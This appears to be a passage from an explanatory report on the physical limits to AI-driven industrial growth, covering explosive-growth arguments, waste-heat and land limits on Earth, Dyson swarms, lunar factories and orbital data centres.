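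Shares are an awkward measure of how fast industry can expand, because a fuel's share rises slowly if other fuels are growing too. New Energy World notes that new sources have mostly added to old ones without replacing them. Total energy use is a better measure, and it has doubled roughly every three decades. Coal use grew faster than that during its rise. Its share went from 5 to 50 per cent in 60 years, so even if total energy use had stayed constant, coal use would have doubled every 18 years.

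Eighteen years is still much longer than one year. But people mined the coal, laid the pipes and built the engines in all these transitions, so Smil's record gives a good estimate of how fast an energy system changes when it depends on human labour. It cannot show how much of the delay came from the shortage of labour and how much from the long life of equipment, the building of networks and the time that [experiments and construction](#) take.

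### Weighing the objections together

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to "explosive growth", which they define as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years. They judged how likely each objection was to prevent such growth if AI could replace human workers.

| Objection | What it puts in doubt | Likelihood that it prevents explosive growth |
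|---|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | Full automation | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Full automation | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | Full automation | Unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Full automation | Very unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Growth after automation | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too difficult | Growth after automation | Very unlikely |
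| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Growth after automation | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws set a limit | Growth after automation | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Measurement | Unlikely |

Even if each of nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, there can still be a large chance that one of them will. Erdil and Besiroglu put explosive growth this century at "about as likely as not" if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, and consider any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. Several of the obstacles depend on the same unknowns, so Erdil and Besiroglu do not simply add them together. If tasks are easy to substitute for one another, for instance, regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human services all become weaker obstacles.

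Their main positive argument is that production and research reinforce each other. More output pays for more machines and AI workers, which produce more goods and more inventions. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1 per cent, and r the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort increases by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if β + r is greater than 1. Estimates for the United States put r at about 0.32, so β need only exceed about 0.68. The exponents in Hanson's model add up to a β of 0.77, which is high enough, but his model leaves out this feedback because he let technology improve at a fixed rate.

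A second calculation does not assume faster research and starts from the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and assuming that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Growth would then pass 30 per cent a year if the economy invested a fifth of its output. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, so it is much more convincing for office work than for mining or construction.

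For energy and industry, the most important objection in the table is the shortage of land, energy or capital. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. Even the limit on land would allow about 17 years of growth at 30 per cent a year, so neither limit would stop explosive growth from starting. The limit on capital, such as factories and equipment, is harder to judge. China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent at its fastest, and Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could plausibly help the world double that peak to about 30 per cent. But China could buy machinery and copy designs from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

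## The case that growth on Earth must soon stop

Regulation, weak links and slow construction could each delay an industrial explosion, but some writers think growth would run into physical limits whatever its speed, because a planet of fixed size holds only so much material and can shed only so much heat. They have mostly written about limits centuries away, but industry would reach the same limits within about a decade if it doubled every year.

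### Entropy and the economy

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen developed much of the theory behind this view in 1971. He started from entropy, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system normally cannot fall. A lump of coal has low entropy because its energy is concentrated. After it burns, the same amount of energy still exists, but it is spread through slightly warmer air and can't drive an engine.

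*Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* quotes Georgescu-Roegen's description of the whole economy as a process that turns low entropy into high entropy, or "irrevocable waste". Factories can recycle metal, but only by using more energy, which nobody can recycle. He distinguished the stock of minerals and fuels in the ground, which people can use as quickly as they like, from sunlight, which arrives at a fixed rate. If S is the usable stock and r the amount people use each year, industrial civilisation lasts S/r years. On this reasoning, robots that dug faster would only shorten that time.

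The second law alone does not determine when growth must stop. Earth is not an isolated system, since it takes in concentrated energy from the Sun and radiates dispersed heat to space, and Georgescu-Roegen accepted that this delays the law's effects. With enough energy, industry can also recover scattered metal, so whether minerals would run out depends partly on energy. In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, the physicist Reiner Kümmel (2024) restates the principle more modestly, saying that nothing happens without energy conversion and entropy production. Every factory therefore produces heat, which provides a much firmer basis for calculation than S/r.

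### The heat limit

The physicist Tom Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing at its historical pace, which he took as 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. Starting from 18 TW, energy use would exceed the energy in all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years. If all that energy turned to heat on Earth, the surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the same time. Murphy offers this calculation as proof that growth must end well before then, and he thinks energy use will more probably peak within decades as fossil fuels decline.

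Trouble would start long before the oceans boiled. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so heat released at a rate of P watts adds

P / (5.1 × 10¹⁴) watts per square metre

on average. Today's 20 TW adds 0.04 W/m². Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reach the same figure and compare it with the 2.7 W/m² that human-made greenhouse gases add. One petawatt (PW, or 1,000 TW) of new heat would add about 2 W/m², nearly three-quarters of the present greenhouse effect from human activity.

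Converting this to a temperature requires an estimate of climate sensitivity, which is the eventual surface warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A common central estimate is 3 °C. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 W/m², so each watt per square metre would cause 0.77 °C of warming. If waste heat acts in the same way, 1 PW would cause about 1.5 °C of warming on top of whatever greenhouse gases cause. That figure would be 1 °C if the sensitivity were 2 °C, and 2.5 °C if it were 5 °C.

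| Heat released | Doublings from 20 TW | Added heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 TW | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 PW | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 PW | 7.6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| 8 PW | 8.6 | 15.7 | 12 |

Energy use would therefore reach 1 PW in fewer than six doublings. This would take about two centuries at one doubling every 35 years, and less than six years at one doubling a year.

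Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula that gives less warming:

ΔT / T₀ ≈ Q / ((1 − A)S)

Here T₀ is the present surface temperature (288 degrees above absolute zero), Q the added heat, S the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and A the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. For 2 W/m² of added heat, the formula gives 0.6 °C of warming. It ignores changes in the atmosphere as the planet warms, and Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. They tested it on a published scenario in which the United States and western Europe release 1.2 W/m² by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in full climate simulations. The test also shows that industrial regions would warm well before the global average.

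The last two rows of the table match thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and 12 °C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for mammals like us. Enough further warming would start a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that in climate models this begins when sunlight increases by between 10 per cent and more than 21 per cent. The same energy released as heat would be about 12 to 26 PW, which is only nine or ten doublings of today's energy use.

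Two published figures need correcting. Murphy says the present imbalance between the energy Earth absorbs and emits, about 1 W/m², is ten times as large as waste heat. But he divided waste heat by the area of Earth's disc, which is a quarter of its surface area. When both are averaged over the whole surface, the imbalance is about 25 times as large. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet could not pass about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale before the planet lost its liquid water. But 0.9 on that scale is 1 PW, which by their own formula would warm the planet by only 0.6 °C. They expect a planet to start losing its water at 42 °C of warming, which by the same formula would take about 70 PW, or about 1.1 on the scale.

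Their estimate of how long growth can last is more robust. They find that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. A tenfold error in the amount of heat the planet can tolerate would shift that date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 230 years.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) apply the argument to computers in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. They expect heat to become the main bottleneck on AI within decades if computation keeps growing exponentially, but they don't give a figure for the limit. Data centres now release about 55 GW, or 0.0001 W/m², and would need 14 doublings to reach 1 PW. That would take about 70 years at the pace the IEA forecasts to 2030, which is about one doubling every five years. The potential capacity of the largest AI sites has recently doubled every seven months, and at that pace it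 would take about eight years. Zhu and Zhu also claim that Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum capacity, but a warmer surface radiates more, and today's waste heat is a minute fraction of what the planet emits.

### Why the source matters

A power station that burns coal, splits uranium or fuses hydrogen releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and all of it ends up as extra heat on Earth. A typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, according to *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), and nuclear plants do no better. The electricity also becomes heat when somebody uses it, so each watt of electricity adds three watts of heat in total. Fusion plants would add about as much if they drove steam turbines. Satellites that beamed power down would leave their conversion losses in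 space, but all the energy that reached Earth would still add heat.

Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the soil anyway. The energy might run a motor first, but it still ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. This is nearly right for wind, but solar panels are usually darker than the ground, so they absorb light that Earth would otherwise have reflected to space.

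The size of this effect follows from three numbers. Suppose the ground reflects a share A_g of the light, the panel reflects A_p, and the panel turns a share η into electricity. The extra heat per watt of electricity is then

(A_g − A_p) / η

Bright desert sand reflects roughly 40 per cent of sunlight and a dark panel perhaps 10 per cent, so the panel absorbs about 30 per cent more of the incoming light. At 22 per cent efficiency, the extra heat is 0.30/0.22, or about 1.4 watts for every watt of electricity. Dark panels on bright desert could therefore warm the planet about as much as the same power beamed from space.

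| Source of electricity | New heat per watt of electricity | Electricity available for 1 PW of new heat |
|---|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion with steam turbines | about 3 W | 330 TW |
| Power beamed from space | a little over 1 W | just under 1,000 TW |
| Panels on bright desert (reflects 40%) | 1.4 W | 730 TW |
| Panels on grass or crops (reflects 20%) | 0.45 W | 2,200 TW |
| Panels on ground as dark as the panels | about 0 | no heat limit |

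The desert figure is somewhat too high, because air and dust stop part of the reflected light from escaping. Better panels would also lower it, to 0.75 watts at 40 per cent efficiency. Balbi and Lingam get a much lower value, 0.3 watts, but they assume perfectly black panels that convert all the light they absorb. They add that measurements around existing solar farms have found local warming in some places and cooling in others, so extrapolating to whole continents is uncertain.

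### The land limit

Land also limits growth. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, each square metre of land receives roughly 180 watts of sunlight, of which a solar panel with 22 per cent efficiency would turn about 40 watts into electricity. Panels covering all 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres of Earth's land, including every forest, field, city and ice sheet, would produce about 6 PW. That is 300 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings, though electricity does more useful work per joule than fuel.

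This land limit of 6 PW is a tenth of what Davidson and colleagues thought solar power on Earth might provide, and less than the 10 PW that Davidson and Hadshar's 10¹⁴ robots would need. Collecting more from the ground would require better panels or covering a large part of the sea. The panels would also warm the planet. If land reflects a fifth to a quarter of sunlight on average, covering all of it would add 3 to 4 PW of heat, enough to raise temperatures by 4 to 6 °C.

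Even a tenth of the land limit, 600 TW, would take 15 million square kilometres of solar panels, about the area of all the world's cropland and more than one and a half times that of the Sahara. Panels on farmland or forest would block the light that plants need to provide food and habitat. Panels on bright desert would harm fewer living things, but they would absorb about 0.8 PW more light than the bare ground, eventually warming the planet by about 1.2 °C. Murphy suspects that the pressure on ecosystems is already too great to sustain at today's scale of energy use, which is one-thirtieth of 600 TW.

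### More value from the same energy

Economists usually reply that growth means more value, which need not mean more energy. Abbot and Malani put the relationship into an identity:

g_P = g_N + g_y − g_a

The growth rate of energy use equals the growth rate of population plus that of income per person, minus that of the value people get from each unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54 per cent a year, income per person by 1.73 per cent and value per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent, which gives 2.07 per cent for energy use. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year. The runaway greenhouse would then be between 1,500 and 2,000 years away instead of about 300.

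In a fuller model by Abbot and Malani, invention depends on the size of the workforce and on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. Small changes in the second factor move the date from less than 100 years away to never. They treat this as a reason to distrust all such dates, including Murphy's.

Under full automation, machines would do the work, so the number of people would no longer limit energy use. If output doubled every year while energy use stayed level, the value produced from each unit of energy would have to double every year too. If that value grew only at its historical rate of 1.2 per cent a year, energy use would still nearly double each year.

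Murphy has a separate answer, which applies even to slow growth. If physical production stopped growing when it made up half the economy, and the economy still grew tenfold each century, physical goods would be 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food, energy and materials would cost almost nothing. He finds this absurd because everyone needs these goods and their supply is fixed, so one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. If other activities could never exceed three-quarters of the economy, a share he picked for illustration, total output would double once more and then stop growing.

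Murphy in effect treats physical goods as a weak link, so how much growth remains depends on the elasticity of substitution, as it did for automation. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy accounts for about 2 per cent of output. If energy supply were fixed and everything else became unlimited, output could grow 50-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, about fivefold at 0.3, and without limit at 1 or more. The first two figures both exceed Murphy's single doubling, although his physical sector includes food and materials as well as energy.

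Efficiency also has physical limits. Murphy notes that electric motors already convert 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Computing has much more room to improve. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and Zhu and Zhu point out that real chips release many orders of magnitude more. They also suggest that AI could reduce civilisation's total heat by routing ships better and running institutions with less waste. Their example, in which one joule of computing saves ten elsewhere, is hypothetical, and they concede that cheaper production tends to raise demand, which could use up the savings.

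In Curtis and Lugauer's model of heat and growth, higher temperatures damage both output and the growth of technology. They find that long-run growth settles at the rate at which heat per unit of output falls. By their measure, that rate was 0.4 per cent a year from 1970 to 2022, and if it stays there, growth eventually slows to match it. If heat per unit of output instead falls by more than 1.9 per cent a year, the rate at which technology grows, heat never becomes a problem. The principle is sound, but the model puts the warming far too early. It projects 1 to 2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100, whereas energy use growing at 1.5 per cent a year would reach only about 60 TW by then and add roughly 0.1 °C.

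Even if decoupling happens, Murphy's main point still holds for energy and industry. An economy that grows richer without using more energy has either stopped expanding its physical production or is expanding it only as fast as its machines become more efficient.

### Cooling the planet or moving industry away

People could also cool the Earth to offset the heat from using more energy. Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, so reflecting slightly under 1 per cent of it would offset 1 PW of heat. Balbi and Lingam mention doing this with reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space, but warn that it would leave less light for solar panels. Removing all the greenhouse gases that people have added would offset another 1.4 PW.

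Abbot and Malani conclude that solar geoengineering would barely delay the limit if energy use kept growing exponentially. Even blocking all sunlight would offset the heat from only about 120 PW of energy use, seven doublings beyond 1 PW, and would kill every plant on Earth. But solar geoengineering might be very useful to a civilisation that meant to stop at a few petawatts.

Moving industry off Earth would remove the limit for whatever moved, since its heat would never reach the ground. Abbot and Malani grant that this would make Murphy's argument moot. Moving only the power stations would help much less.

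### What the limit rules out

Even without such measures, growth would stop at 1 PW only if someone chose to stop it, because 1 PW is a threshold of harm and factories could physically keep running beyond it. Most machines tolerate more heat than people and crops do. Oceans also warm slowly, so the full 1.5 °C of warming would arrive decades or longer after the heat that caused it. An industry that doubled every year could pass several thresholds before temperatures rose much.

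Anyone who wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to stop increasing energy use there somewhere between 10 and 30 PW, unless they dimmed the Sun or took most of their power from sunlight already reaching the surface. Growth on Earth therefore could not continue for much more than 350 years at one doubling every 35 years, or for much more than ten years at one doubling a year. There would still be room for the first five or six doublings, which would give a civilisation about fifty times today's energy. The heat budget is the same whether industry uses it up in six years or two hundred, so it is not evidence of which is more likely.

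## The case for moving industry into space

Industry that moved off Earth would escape the planet's heat limit and could draw on the Sun, which emits 19 trillion times the power people use now. Writers who expect industry to double every year or so therefore see growth on Earth as a short first stage. Their proposals are well within physical limits, but they depend on machines that nobody has built.

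### From shell to swarm

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson reasoned that a growing civilisation would eventually want all its star's light, and that astronomers could look for the heat its structures gave off. Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* quotes his figures. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply population and industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years (doubling every year would take 40 years). Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Jupiter's material could then form a shell around the Sun, at twice Earth's distance, that was 2 to 3 metres thick, enough to hold homes and machinery.

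Dyson called this layer a shell, meaning a vast number of separate objects in orbit. A solid shell would collapse, because only the strength of its material would hold it up against the Sun's gravity. The stress in a shell of density ρ and radius R is ρgR/2, where g is the Sun's gravity at that distance. An iron shell at Earth's distance would have to bear 3.5 trillion pascals, thousands of times more than strong steel can. Making it thicker would not help, because the weight would rise as fast as the strength. The Sun would also exert no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so a small push would set the shell drifting until it hit the Sun. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) also rules out a solid shell because of stress and instability.

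Separate collectors have neither problem. Each orbits the Sun as a planet does and needs only enough strength to hold its own shape.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). It argues that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies, which makes the absence of alien visitors more puzzling. The six hours are how long a finished swarm would have to run to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that machines will eventually be able to do any task, including building more machines.

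Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury as the source of material for solar collectors. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's average distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of the planet's mass would cover it with 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider this ample because they expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

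The work would proceed in a loop. Solar panels power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material off the planet. Factories turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it drives more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions about this loop:

- It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
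- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that strikes them to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest breaks down and refines rock or goes to waste.
- Turning a load of material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

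Nearly all of the 31 years is spent building up the swarm from its first square kilometre. The total energy required accounts for little of that time. Pulling Mercury completely apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Even after the losses in the list, a finished swarm could supply that in about 40 hours.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square metre of collector receives about 9 kilowatts of sunlight and delivers 3 kilowatts, of which 300 watts are used to lift material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so 300 watts lift roughly a tonne a year. Half of that tonne is usable and makes about 130 square metres of new collector. A collector would therefore take under three days to supply as much energy as was used to make it, but new collectors would take five years to start working. Even with this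 delay, the swarm's area would double about every eight months.

The five-year delay therefore matters more than anything else in the list. In a simplified version of the model, the project would take about 60 years with a ten-year delay and about ten years with a one-year delay. Delivering only a tenth of the power to Mercury would add about 20 years, and starting with a hundredth of the solar panels would add four or five.

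The delay also hides the model's most important assumption, that energy is the only input that limits growth. Mines, launchers and refineries would have to double every eight months along with the collectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that enough of them would always be ready. They say that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop is possible. That is true of details that only change the time needed from 30 years to 60, but the dispute about self-replicating industry is over whether machines can close the loop at all.

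Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) classes moving industry into space as exploratory engineering, the use of known physics to work out what people might one day build. Such work has succeeded before. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, and a liquid-fuelled rocket got there 41 years later. Epoch AI admits to picking successful examples, and the long wait also shows that even a sound calculation may be little help in predicting when something will be built. Epoch AI suggests repeating such studies with explicit assumptions about how many AI workers there are and how fast they think.

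### The heat on Mercury

Mercury could not shed the heat from the power that the plan would eventually send to it. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman applies the law that a hot surface of area A and temperature T radiates at most σAT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If the Sun's whole output turned to heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) to radiate it away, and the launchers would melt long before that.

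A temperature limit on the machinery therefore limits how quickly it can lift the planet. The table uses the blogger's assumption that each joule of lifting releases one joule of heat on the surface.

| Surface temperature | Significance | Heat Mercury can shed (watts) | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Many metals stay solid | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt at about this point | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 850 years |
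| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil at about this point | 3 × 10²⁰ | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 1 × 10²¹ | 53 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that for every joule spent lifting material, nine go to other uses. If all the refining took place on the planet, that split could make these times nine times longer. The 31-year figure for dismantling Mercury is therefore much too low.

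A civilisation could still build an enormous swarm within the heat limit. Even with the surface at 1,000 K and the less favourable split, machines could lift enough material each year to add collectors supplying about 30 million times today's energy use. Lighter collectors would help more. Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 8 grams per square metre, so a full sphere would need 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If half the lifted material was usable, the 850 years in the table would fall to about three.

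That much material is also only a seventh of the asteroid belt, and thequantummilkman notes that asteroids are easier to leave and spread their heat over many separate bodies. But besides the film, a collector needs struts, engines that turn light into power and equipment to beam that power away. These all add mass, and nobody knows how little of them a working collector would need.

### Starting on the Moon

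Engineers have also studied how such an industry might begin. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes and was meant to build its own equivalent from lunar soil in a year. Armstrong and Sandberg cite it to support their assumption that machines could build factories. They take their upper limit on a replicator's size from another 1980 design, an interstellar probe by the engineer Robert Freitas. Its self-copying part would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to reproduce, largely because it would have gathered its fusion fuel slowly.

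These two designs suggest how uncertain the replication time is. If 100 tonnes of equipment doubled every year, it would pass 10 million tonnes after 17 years. If it doubled every 500 years, the same growth would take 8,500 years. Both designs were paper studies, so neither gives a measured replication time.

The physicist Philip Metzger and his colleagues modelled a more gradual start in 2013. Their lunar industry would develop through about six generations of equipment over some 20 years. The first machines would be crude and depend on parts from Earth. Each generation would make a larger share of its own parts, until the last needed no imports. In the smaller case, 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon would grow to 156 tonnes, which is fewer than four doublings in two decades. With 41 tonnes and faster manufacturing, it would grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes. The larger case starts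 with about three times as much equipment but could end with more than 250 times as much, so the outcome depends mainly on the assumed manufacturing speed.

Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium, which could be made into structures, glass, solar cells and electrical conductors. It contains very little carbon, nitrogen, chlorine or copper, and most of its known hydrogen is in ice near the poles. Factories on Earth use these scarce elements in steel, plastics, lubricants, chip-making chemicals and the acids that separate metals. A lunar factory would have to use substitutes, recycle the elements almost perfectly or import them.

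Importing a small share of each machine from Earth might be tolerable at first, but imports would grow with the industry. An industry adding 10 million tonnes a year would need 400,000 tonnes of imports if 4 per cent of that mass had to come from Earth, or 4,000 launches of 100 tonnes each. Asteroids could supply some of what the Moon lacks, since certain types are rich in carbon and water, but using them would mean working across far greater distances.

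### Computers in orbit

The first industry to move into space may be computing, because its products weigh nothing and travel by radio or laser. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). The satellite is the first orbital test for Project Suncatcher, Google's research into data centres powered by sunlight in orbit. Google confirmed contact with it soon after launch (Formosa Deportiva, *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*).

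The test is small. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* puts the four chips' combined power at about that of one data-centre server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. Google plans to operate them for about a year. Before the launch, Google exposed its chips to as much radiation as they would receive in five years in space. The radiation caused errors, but restarting the chips usually cleared them. The start-up Starcloud had already put a more widely used AI chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small model on it.

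SpaceX has much larger plans. In June 2026 it described a satellite 70 metres across with 150 kilowatts of computing, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). The satellite was still a plan, despite the article's title. The US Federal Communications Commission has since given conditional permission for a constellation of up to a million satellites, called Starmind. The permission lapses unless SpaceX has the first one working by 25 November 2033, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

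The company's own targets are much earlier. Formosa Deportiva reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest". Its chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, promised a first deployment in 2027. These are statements of intent from a company that sells launches. The orbital tests so far show that a few chips can work in space, but they don't show that a data centre there could be cheap.

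The main attraction of space is steady sunlight. Google says a panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. This is consistent with sunlight above the atmosphere being about 7.5 times as strong as the average on land.

Mass is a greater difficulty. Suppose a complete satellite, including its panels, computers and radiators, provides 100 watts per kilogram. One terawatt, a twentieth of the world's present energy use, would then require 10 million tonnes of satellites. Launching them 100 tonnes at a time would take 100,000 launches, or 27 a day for ten years. This would cost $10 trillion at $1,000 per kilogram, or $1 trillion at $100 per kilogram. Manufacturing is less of an obstacle, since the world already makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year.

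Repairs would add to the cost. On Earth a technician can replace a failed chip or pump in minutes, but satellites without repair robots would lose capacity with each failure. If satellites lasted five years, keeping one terawatt in orbit would take 20,000 launches a year indefinitely. Full automation could provide the repair robots, but they would still need a supply of spare parts, which is one reason to want factories on the Moon.

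Cooling is easier than it first appears. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite must radiate all of it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

2εσT⁴ watts per square metre,

where ε measures how well its surface radiates and is about 0.9 for a good one. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this comes to about 0.8 kilowatts. One terawatt would need some 1,200 square kilometres of radiators, but its solar panels would cover about 3,300 square kilometres at 22 per cent efficiency, so the radiators would be the smaller part.

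The published Starmind figures are consistent with this. New Atlas reports that each satellite has 110 square metres of two-sided radiator and up to 250 kilowatts of electricity. To shed 150 kilowatts, the radiators would have to run at about 67 °C, which is practical for computer chips. Shedding 250 kilowatts continuously would require about 113 °C, which is too hot for most chips. Both temperatures would be somewhat higher in practice because a satellite near Earth also absorbs heat from the planet.

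A million satellites at full power would provide 250 GW. That is more than four times what the IEA says all data centres now use, but only an eightieth of the world's energy use. It would take 4 billion such satellites to reach one petawatt, the level at which waste heat would begin to warm Earth seriously. Launching everything from Earth stops making sense at that scale, so the case for space industry depends on factories that can use material already in space.

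### What the power might be for

Sending the power back to Earth would defeat much of the purpose, since it would end up as heat on the ground. Most of a swarm's energy would have to be used in space, for manufacturing, transport or computing. Computing has the most obvious value to people on Earth, because sending its results down adds little heat.

How much computing a swarm could power depends ultimately on the minimum heat from erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory cell without keeping a record of what it held. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this minimum is

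E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below this cost, though today's chips erase it constantly.

By the same formula, each erasure at 30 K would use a tenth as much energy as at 300 K, which is a reason to run computers cold. But a radiator at 30 K sheds only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the same radiator would support a thousandth as many erasures per second. For the same computing rate, running cold would therefore save energy but require more building material, so a civilisation would prefer it only if energy were the scarcer of the two.

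*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much computing each level of energy use could support. Sharma takes 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, and 10¹⁶ operations per second as the equivalent of a human brain. Estimates for the brain can be up to ten times higher or lower, and matching the brain's speed would not by itself reproduce a mind.

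| Power | Operations per second, using all of it | Brain equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Today, 2 × 10¹³ W | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 billion |
| Type I, 10¹⁶ W | 10²⁸ | 1 trillion |
| The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 3.8 × 10²² |

If a Type I civilisation spent 1 per cent of its power on computing, it would have roughly one brain equivalent for each person alive today. One per cent of the Sun's output would provide about 47 billion per person. Sharma puts this at "several billion", which is too low by his own figures. He regards anything beyond Type I as a thought experiment.

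These figures also suggest a reason not to hurry into space. Making chips a thousand times more efficient would provide as much extra computing as a thousandfold increase in energy, without mining anything or warming the planet. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, leaves room for improvements of that size, though exactly how much is hard to say because one arithmetic operation involves many bit erasures. Computing would require a swarm only if demand kept growing after efficiency stopped improving.

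### Keeping a swarm intact

A complete swarm would also need constant traffic control. At Earth's distance, objects orbit the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, and those on crossing orbits can collide at similar speeds. A one-gram fragment moving that fast carries as much energy as about 100 grams of TNT. Each collision would throw out many more fragments, which would hit other collectors.

Lacki calculated how soon this would start in a swarm with nobody in control. If the orbits are random and the swarm is about as thick as its distance from the Sun, the average time before a collector suffers a collision is roughly

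t = (orbital period) / (2πF)

where F is the share of the sky around the Sun that the collectors cover. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance, F is 1 and t is about two months. In his model, the cascade of fragments could then grind the whole swarm down within days. Smaller swarms are much safer. By the same formula, one that covered 1 per cent of the sky would have about 16 years, and one that covered 0.01 per cent would have 1,600.

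Lacki recommends arranging a swarm in circular belts whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun, so that no two belts cross. But the gravity of other bodies would slowly pull the belts out of line, and Jupiter's would destroy an untended swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years. If the swarm were made of heavy habitats, its own gravity could disrupt it within millennia. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm is much lighter, and by Lacki's formula this would take about three million years.

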